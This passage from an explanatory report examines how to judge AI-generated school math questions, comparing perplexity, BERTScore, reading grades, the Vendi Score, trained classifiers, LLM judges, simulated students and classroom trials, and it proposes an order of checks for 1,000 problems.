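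Larger changes were easier to detect. When human writers no longer had the theme phrase, the average BERTScore of their questions fell from 0.860 to 0.758, and their novelty rating rose from 3.10 to 4.25.

### Copies hidden in an average

An average over a whole collection can't reveal copying. If a generator reproduces one GSM8K problem word for word, the copy's similarity to its source is 100. But that match raises the copy's average similarity to all 8,792 GSM8K problems by less than 0.002 points, and the papers report scores to one decimal place. A generator that only copied random GSM8K problems would average about 84.5, almost the same as the teacher-approved set's 84.3.

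A high average also doesn't suggest copying, because new problems of the same kind score high too. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. When other people were shown four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They could barely tell the new problems from the old ones, although nobody had copied them.

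Similarity to the nearest existing question is more informative than the average similarity. The invented figures in this table show how the two can differ.

| Text | Average similarity to the collection | Similarity to the nearest question |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of an existing problem | 84.5 | 100 |
| New problem of the same kind | 84.5 | 90 |
| Paragraph from a car manual | 78 | 82 |

The nearest-question score separates the copy from the new problem, but it also ranks the car manual as the most novel text. A novelty measure therefore needs a separate check that the text is usable. *OpenSIR* (2025) uses both in a system that invents math problems to train a language model. A problem scores higher the further its embedding is from those of all existing problems, and a separate difficulty score penalizes problems that are too easy, too hard or malformed. Even so, embedding distance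 might rate the bus problem as more novel than the apple problem with the new structure.

### Repetition within a set

Within-set BERTScore has the same weakness as the average over a collection. A set of 250 problems contains 31,125 pairs. If ten problems were exact repeats of ten others, the average would rise by only about 0.005 points, though a student would notice the repeats. The average is better at showing that a whole set is rather uniform. Finding individual repeats requires checking the most similar pairs. While collecting GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues calculated similarity scores between pairs of problems and used them to give feedback to writers who might be reusing templates.

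The Vendi Score turns similarities into something easier to interpret, an estimate of how many different items a set contains. For a set of *n* items, it uses the eigenvalues λ of the table of similarities between them, after dividing the table by *n*:

$$\text{Vendi Score} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

For two items with a similarity of *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. Two identical items count as one, and two with a similarity of 0 count as two. With a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, so the pair counts as about 1.4 items.

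Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks*, applied the Vendi Score to programming exercises. A Qwen model wrote 50 Python exercises for each combination of a theme, such as cooking, and a concept, such as loops. The researchers removed exercises that were invalid, irrelevant or unclear, so that nonsense couldn't count as variety. By the Vendi Score, the rest amounted to only about eight different exercises per combination. When the prompt told the model to brainstorm unusual ideas about the theme before turning to the programming concept, the number rose to about 12.

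Three experts grouped similar exercises by hand and counted about nine kinds with an ordinary step-by-step prompt and 16 with the brainstorming prompt. The automatic score was therefore too low but showed the same improvement. Each expert worked on a different theme, so nobody could check whether they would have grouped the same exercises in the same way.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) reports that language models repeat both themselves and each other on open-ended requests. In its main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the results formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. If this also happens with school questions, switching models may give a teacher less variety than expected.

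However, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that the original study overstated the effect. Rivers also dominated their sample, making up 80.5% of the time metaphors, but they found many smaller groups instead of a second main cluster. They also measured the similarity between pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, a level that the original study had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

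School questions have the same problem, because two fraction questions for the same standard share vocabulary and format even if their mathematics differs. A cut-off for "too similar" therefore has to be based on pairs that a teacher considers different.

A high diversity score also isn't a sign of a more capable model. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.59 between models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and their scores on a benchmark that measures the average dissimilarity of a model's answers to the same prompt.

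### Memorised problems and low perplexity

A question can have low perplexity because the generator copied a problem that the scoring model had memorised, so low perplexity doesn't show that a question is original.

The GSM1k study offers some evidence of this. Zhang and colleagues found that some models were up to 8% less accurate on the new problems than on GSM8K, although people solved both at about the same rate. They also calculated each model's average log-probability per character on GSM8K's test problems, a measure much like perplexity that doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens. Models that gave these problems a higher probability tended to lose more accuracy on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.36. One would expect this if some models had partly memorised GSM8K.

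Some models were clear exceptions. The LLEMMA models gave GSM8K a high probability but lost hardly any accuracy on the new problems, and their developers had found very few GSM8K problems in the training data. One version of Mixtral-8x22b gave GSM8K the highest probability of any model and another gave it the lowest, yet both lost similar amounts of accuracy. High probability, and therefore low perplexity, isn't enough to identify memorised text.

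A more direct test is to change the wording. Zhang and colleagues mention a method by Xu and colleagues that checks whether a model favours the original version of a question over close variants. Replacing "gives" with "hands" in the apple problem should make the text much less predictable if the model has memorised it, but should matter less if the problem is merely simple.

Differences in accuracy between existing and new problems have probably become less useful for detecting memorisation. By June 2024, the best models scored above 95% on GSM8K, and a model that can solve nearly every problem would lose little accuracy on new ones even if it had memorised the existing ones.

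The MATHWELL generator's low perplexity probably doesn't come from wholesale copying of GSM8K. GSM8K's average perplexity is well above that of the teacher-approved set, so a generator that copied GSM8K at random would have a higher average. This doesn't rule out occasional copying, or copying from other sources.

### Measuring novelty beyond wording

*GENIE* (2026) describes a measure that applies a set of questions about features to each text and compares the answers with those for a defined population of other texts. In creative writing, the score changed when the researchers altered a feature and stayed stable when they only paraphrased the text. Existing measures of novelty and diversity either depended on the wording or responded to irrelevant properties. For the apple problem, useful questions might be which quantity is unknown and whether the student has to calculate or explain. But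 the researchers did not test the measure extensively outside creative writing.

In *From Memorization to Creation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models write new educational questions based on examples. Three OpenAI models then voted on whether each question differed enough from its example. Rewording or reordering alone counted as repetition, a rule that would reject some questions a teacher might want for practice. In computer science, 75% of one Qwen model's questions passed when the prompt asked the model to work out the topic and Bloom level, and 99% passed when the prompt specified both.

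On 1,200 social-science questions, the judges agreed with experts about novelty 91% of the time on average. This is weak evidence that they can detect repetition, because they passed nearly every question. In one set of 100, they passed every question but agreed with the experts only 87% of the time, so they must have missed about 13 that the experts considered repetitive. The judges had even more trouble identifying a new demand on the student, and agreed with the experts on a question's Bloom level only 47% of the time.

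## Which checks do better, and what use remains for the three scores?

A better check would find the faults the three scores miss, such as a missing number, a wrong solution or a poor fit to the standard. Researchers have trained classifiers on teachers' verdicts, used language models to judge questions, and simulated students. Most tests of these methods have been small.

### Classifiers trained on human verdicts

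A classifier learns from labelled examples to predict the label of a new problem. In the MATHWELL study, Christ and colleagues trained a separate copy of DistilBERT, a small language model, for each of their three criteria. They had between 2,660 and 3,234 labelled problems per criterion and kept a tenth for testing.

Most of these problems were good, so a program that approved everything would seem accurate. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of good problems approved and the share of faulty ones caught, so guessing scores 50%. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

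| Criterion | Share of labelled problems that pass | Correct verdicts | Balanced accuracy | Faulty problems caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | 82.3% | 78.9% | 61.9% | 36% |
| Accurate solution | 85.8% | 81.6% | 53.8% | 15% |
| Appropriate | 80.1% | 82.7% | 72.0% | 55% |

On the first two criteria, the classifier was right less often than if it had approved every problem. The classifier for accuracy missed about 85% of the wrong solutions, probably because finding them requires arithmetic. Appropriateness was easier to classify, perhaps because the vocabulary reveals an unsuitable topic.

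The area under the curve (AUC) allows a rough comparison between the classifiers and perplexity. It is the share of cases in which a check scores a random passing problem above a random failing one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the finished MATHWELL generator's problems, the classifiers scored 0.60 for solvability and 0.67 for appropriateness, while perplexity scored about 0.52 for the overall verdict. On LLEMMA's problems, however, the three classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.54, below perplexity's 0.64. They had been trained on problems from a fine-tuned Llama-2, and that training evidently didn't carry over to LLEMMA's.

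The EDUMATH classifier did much better. Christ and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a newer small model, to predict the overall verdict from 3,664 labelled problems. It was right on 79% of the test problems, compared with about 60% for approving every problem, and its AUC was 0.861. That figure may be somewhat inflated. About 650 of the labelled problems were human-written problems from ASDIV, all labelled as passing, so a classifier could get many of them right just by recognising their style.

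Used as a filter, this classifier raised the pass rate of the specially trained Gemma 3 12B from 81.0% to 85.9%, and that of Qwen 3 30B from 87.3% to 94.6%. Suppose the filter keeps a share *g* of Qwen's passing problems and a share *f* of its failing ones. Then

$$\frac{0.873\,g}{0.873\,g + 0.127\,f} = 0.946$$

which gives *f* = 0.39*g*. If the filter keeps 90% of the good problems, for example, it also keeps 35% of the faulty ones. For the trained Gemma model, *f* is 0.70*g*, so the filter helps less. Perhaps the training had already removed the failures that are easiest to recognise. Both estimates depend on the verdicts of Gemma 3 27B, which had also helped to set the classifier's training labels.

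Larger language models also did better in *Leveraging Natural Language Processing Methods to Evaluate Automatically Generated Cloze Questions* (Gorgun, 2024), a study of fill-in-the-blank questions. Conventional classifiers that used linguistic features of the question and its answer were "quite limited in predicting item quality". A fine-tuned BERT model was better, and a version of Llama-2 trained with instructions about item quality was best, at a level Gorgun calls acceptable. Crowd workers supplied the quality labels, so the study doesn't show how well any of these methods would match teachers' judgments.

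### Lists of faults and language models as judges

A list of specific faults is more useful for repairing a question than a single verdict. In *Elementary Math Word Problem Generation using Large Language Models*, Ariyarathne, Bandara and colleagues (2025) checked generated problems for grades 1 to 6 against 12 types of fault. Some concern wording, such as misspellings and incomplete sentences. Others concern the mathematics. In one problem, Amy has 8 candies and eats 10. Another, which can't be solved, says that Levi is painting a picture 5 feet long with a brush 8 inches long, and asks how many more brushes he will need. The remaining faults include unsafe topics and problems that don't suit the requested grade or type.

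Two mathematics teachers rated how serious each of the 12 faults was, and the researchers used the ratings as weights in an overall score. Llama-2 scored 89.6 out of 100, although only 43% of its problems were of the requested type. A problem of the wrong type is no use to a teacher who asked for subtraction, even if it is otherwise well written. A pass rate that counted only problems free of all 12 faults would have been 43% at most.

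Ariyarathne and colleagues then tested whether an LLM judge could find the faults. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each rated 312 problems, and Copilot's ratings agreed most closely with people's. Copilot did well at judging unsafe topics and incomplete sentences, but its ratings correlated less strongly with people's on whether a problem was solvable and whether it fit the grade or type.

The judge was therefore good at finding faults that rarely occurred. None of Llama-2's problems had an unsafe topic, and 99.6% had complete sentences, but only 53% suited the requested grade. The researchers used Copilot for the two easy criteria, topic safety and complete sentences, and had people check the other ten, on 8,561 problems in total. Newer models may judge solvability better, but they would need the same kind of test.

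The final version of the system also uses Gemini to check whether each problem can be solved, and replaces any that can't, for up to two rounds. A more demanding check is to have a strong model solve each problem several times and compare the results with the supplied answer. Human workers checked the GSM8K problems in much the same way.

Running the supplied solution as a program can miss a wrong answer. The MATHWELL generator and competing generators wrote their solutions as short Python functions, and the one for the dog shelter presumably runs without error and returns 61 bags instead of 60. Solving the problem separately would reveal the mistake. However, a capable solver may supply a missing fact without mentioning it. It would probably assume that there are four Ninja Turtles and answer 56 slices every time, so the prompt should also ask the solver to list any fact it needs that the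 problem doesn't state.

Zhou and colleagues provide a more favourable test of an LLM judge. DeepSeek-R1 rated each question in their benchmark from 0 to 2 on five criteria, and the final score was the most common of three ratings. To check these scores, six mathematics teachers rated questions that three models wrote in response to 100 requests.

The judge ranked the three models in the same order as the teachers on four criteria and swapped two adjacent models on solution quality. But a random ordering of three models would match the teachers' order one time in six. The researchers also report a "consistency" for each criterion, which is 1 minus the average gap between the judge's scores and the teachers'. It ranges from 0.885 for solution quality to 0.973 for question format.

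These figures are less impressive than they look because many questions deserve full marks. The judge's consistency was 0.965 on fit to the requested knowledge point, where the three models averaged about 1.98 out of 2. If the 100 requests were typical, a judge that gave every question a 2 would have scored at least about 0.95. The judge agreed least with the teachers on solution quality, where the results are more informative because the models differed more.

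### Simulated students

These judges rate the text of a question without estimating how a class would do on it. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *QG-SMS*, tested whether automatic methods could predict this. They took pairs of existing questions on introductory AI and on relational databases, and used real students' results to establish which question in each pair was easier or discriminated better. For *n* students, where *x<sub>s</sub>* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *T* is the total test score, they define

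$$\text{difficulty index} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} x_s \qquad \text{discrimination} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,T)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_T}$$

A higher difficulty index means an easier question. Discrimination is the correlation between success on the question and the total score. Suppose four students have total scores of 9, 8, 4 and 3. If only the top two answer a question correctly, its difficulty index is 0.5 and its discrimination is 0.98. If only the top and bottom students answer it correctly, the difficulty index is still 0.5 but the discrimination is 0.

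QG-SMS is meant to predict such differences before any student sees the questions. GPT-4o first takes the learning material and generates at least ten simulated students who understand it to varying degrees. It then predicts whether each of them would answer each question correctly, and uses these predictions to decide which question is easier or discriminates better. The method compares two questions, so it doesn't directly give a difficulty value for either.

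In one pair, the first question is about applications of computer vision and the second asks for a statistic from the lecture. A different method, in which several simulated experts debate, predicted that the first would discriminate better between stronger and weaker students because it requires them to apply a concept. But the simulation suggested that even beginners would know the applications, while only attentive students would remember the statistic. The real results matched the simulation. A question at a higher Bloom level may therefore be worse at separating students.

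The table shows how often three methods picked the correct question. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Difficulty, AI | Difficulty, databases | Discrimination, AI | Discrimination, databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 52% | 62% | 66% | 30% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 64% | 67% | 63% | 64% |
| QG-SMS | 69% | 69% | 66% | 67% |

Here BERTScore compares each question with the learning material. The researchers didn't know whether a higher score should mean better discrimination, so they chose the direction that worked better on the AI questions. On the database questions, the same rule was right only 30% of the time, so the opposite rule would have been right 70%. As with perplexity and pass rates, the direction of the relationship depended on the data.

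QG-SMS has a modest lead over asking GPT-4o directly. The lead is clearer when a method has to pick the correct question in both orders. By this stricter standard, QG-SMS was right on about 65% of the difficulty pairs, compared with 55% and 60% for the best other method on each of the two sets. On discrimination, it leads by only three pairs in each set. The questions in every pair differed by at least 0.15 on the property being compared, and smaller differences would be harder to detect. The study did not include elementary mathematics.

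People also find discrimination hard to predict. Three computer-science students with some teaching experience judged 60 of the AI pairs. Their judgments were correct for about 90% of the pairs on difficulty but only 53% on discrimination, although the percentages imply that they judged just 15 pairs on discrimination.

### Answers from real students

Students' answers are the strongest evidence because they show how a question works in practice, but judging a single question takes many answers. In *Open-Ended Questions Need Personalized Feedback*, Van Campenhout, Dittel and colleagues analysed practice questions in electronic textbooks from August 2024 to February 2025. Their data include 1.14 million attempts at 236,511 fill-in-the-blank questions, an average of fewer than five per question.

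If 70% of students can answer a question, the success rate in a sample of five has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. In 21 course sections where instructors assigned the questions, an average of 84.5 students answered each fill-in-the-blank question, which would reduce the standard error to about 5 points. Students who volunteer may also differ from the rest of the class, so assigned questions provide much better evidence.

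The fill-in-the-blank questions came from hand-written rules, and the newer open-ended ones from templates, so these data don't show how well language models write questions. When students had to compare two terms, GPT-4o mini graded their answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers spot-checked the grading but didn't formally validate it, and any errors would distort the measured difficulty.

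Christ and colleagues tested EDUMATH 30B's problems with children. Each worksheet had one generated problem on a topic the children liked and one human-written problem on an ordinary topic. The children solved both, then said which they preferred and why. At the first school, 82 fourth-graders did one worksheet a week for four weeks, and everyone had the same problems, on topics their teachers had suggested. At the second school, 12 children in grades 3 to 5 who were getting extra mathematics help did one or two worksheets each, and the generated problems were tailored to each child's interests.

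| | First school | Second school |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the human-written problem | 68.2% | 73.7% |
| Solved the generated problem | 70.6% | 68.4% |
| Preferred the generated problem | 64.0% | 94.7% |

The differences in solving rates are not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to show that the two kinds of problem are equally hard. The second school returned only 19 worksheets, so its gap of 5.3 points amounts to a single answer. The first school's published percentages imply about 258 stated preferences, and with that many worksheets the true difference could still be several points in either direction.

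The children's preference is clearer, but it may have little to do with who wrote the problem. Nearly half of the reasons children at the first school gave for preferring the generated problem were about its topic, as were 78% at the second school. Children might like a teacher's problem about Superman just as much. Length may also have mattered. In the example worksheet, the human-written problem about collecting milk bottles has 59 words, while the generated one about Superman collecting dog bones has 40.

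The trial can't show whether the children learned more, because it had no tests before and after and no group that practised only with ordinary problems. Teachers had also screened every worksheet, so the results don't apply to unchecked output. The researchers didn't compare children's success on problems with high and low perplexity, BERTScore or reading grades, so the trial doesn't test the three scores either.

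### What the three scores can still do

The scores are still useful for flagging a few problems for a person to check. A very high Flesch-Kincaid grade can reveal an overlong sentence or a string of hard words. The cause may also be one familiar long word, so somebody should read the text before rejecting it.

Unusually high perplexity can reveal garbled text, especially from a weak generator. The cut-off should be based on the generator's own output, for example the 2% of its texts with the highest perplexity, because no fixed limit suits every generator. BERTScore can find near-duplicates if it compares each problem with its closest match, though a teacher still has to read the closest pairs.

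All three scores can also show that a generator's output has changed after an update. Perplexities in the teacher-approved MATHWELL set have a standard deviation of 0.44. If two batches of 250 problems have a similar spread, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.04, so a shift of 0.1 is unlikely to be chance. For the Flesch-Kincaid grade, with a standard deviation of 1.76, the standard error is 0.16, so a shift of half a grade is also unlikely to be chance. Changes to the scoring model or software could also cause a shift, so both must stay the same.

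A shift in the scores is only a reason for teachers to check a new sample. The problems may have improved, as they did when further training turned Gemma 3 12B into EDUMATH 12B. Stable scores don't prove stable quality either, since filtering Qwen's problems barely changed the scores.

### An order of checks for 1,000 problems

It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks and save people's time for what programs can't settle. For 1,000 new word problems, the order could be:

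| Step | Check | What it can find | What to do with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closest match by BERTScore, within the batch and against earlier worksheets | Repeats and copies | Read the closest pairs and drop true duplicates |
| 2 | Reading grade and perplexity | Very hard wording, garbled text | Read the highest 2% on each score |
| 3 | Several independent solutions by a strong model | Missing numbers, contradictions, wrong answers | Repair or discard problems with conflicting answers |
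| 4 | LLM judge or trained classifier, given the exact standard | Wrong grade or standard, unsuitable topics | Discard clear failures and read doubtful cases |
| 5 | Two teachers, on random samples of the kept and discarded problems | Faults that programs miss, and good problems lost | Estimate both error rates |
| 6 | Students, on a sample of the kept problems | Actual difficulty and discrimination | Revise or retire problems that work badly |

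The first step compares 499,500 pairs within the batch, which would take about 43 minutes at the speed reported for BERTScore. The second leaves at most 40 problems for someone to read. An LLM judge of reading level might replace the Flesch-Kincaid formula here, since such judges did better on longer texts.

Suppose that 873 of the 1,000 problems are good, and that the automatic steps together keep 90% of the good ones and 35% of the faulty ones, as in the example based on EDUMATH's filter. They would keep 786 good problems and 44 faulty ones, and discard 170, about half of them good. Replacing the discarded problems takes little effort, but if most of the good ones lost are about fractions, the remaining set will cover the curriculum unevenly, so teachers should also see a sample of the discarded problems.

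One teacher would need almost 28 hours to read all 830 remaining problems at two minutes each, but only about 7 hours to read a random sample of 200. If 11 of the 200 turn out to be faulty, the true rate is probably between 3% and 10%. That estimate is enough to decide whether the generator is worth using. Any unread problem could still be faulty, though, so a teacher should read all ten problems on a worksheet before handing it out, which takes about 20 minutes.

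The last step can cover only some of the problems. At about 85 answers per problem, a trial of all 830 would take about 70,000 answers, while a trial of 30 would take about 2,550. That effort is much easier to justify for high-stakes tests than for ordinary practice.

### What a paper should report

Researchers should report each score in enough detail for others to reproduce it. For perplexity, they should name the exact scoring model and say whether its input included a source passage or the solution. For a reading grade, they should give the software, its version, and how it treats numbers and answer options. For BERTScore, they should give the embedding model and layer, any weighting or rescaling, the comparison set, and how they chose the pairs. They should also report question length alongside all three scores, with the spread as well as the average.

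Above all, a paper that uses a score as evidence of quality should report how well the score separates passing from failing problems. The AUC is convenient for this because researchers can compare it directly with the AUC of a classifier or judge. The paper should also report who gave the verdicts, how often they agreed, and whether the same judge helped choose the training data.

The AUC should be calculated separately for each generator. In the MATHWELL study, LLEMMA generated one sixth of the problems but about a third of the failures. Its failures also had unusually high perplexities, so pooling all six generators would make perplexity look more useful than it is for most of them.
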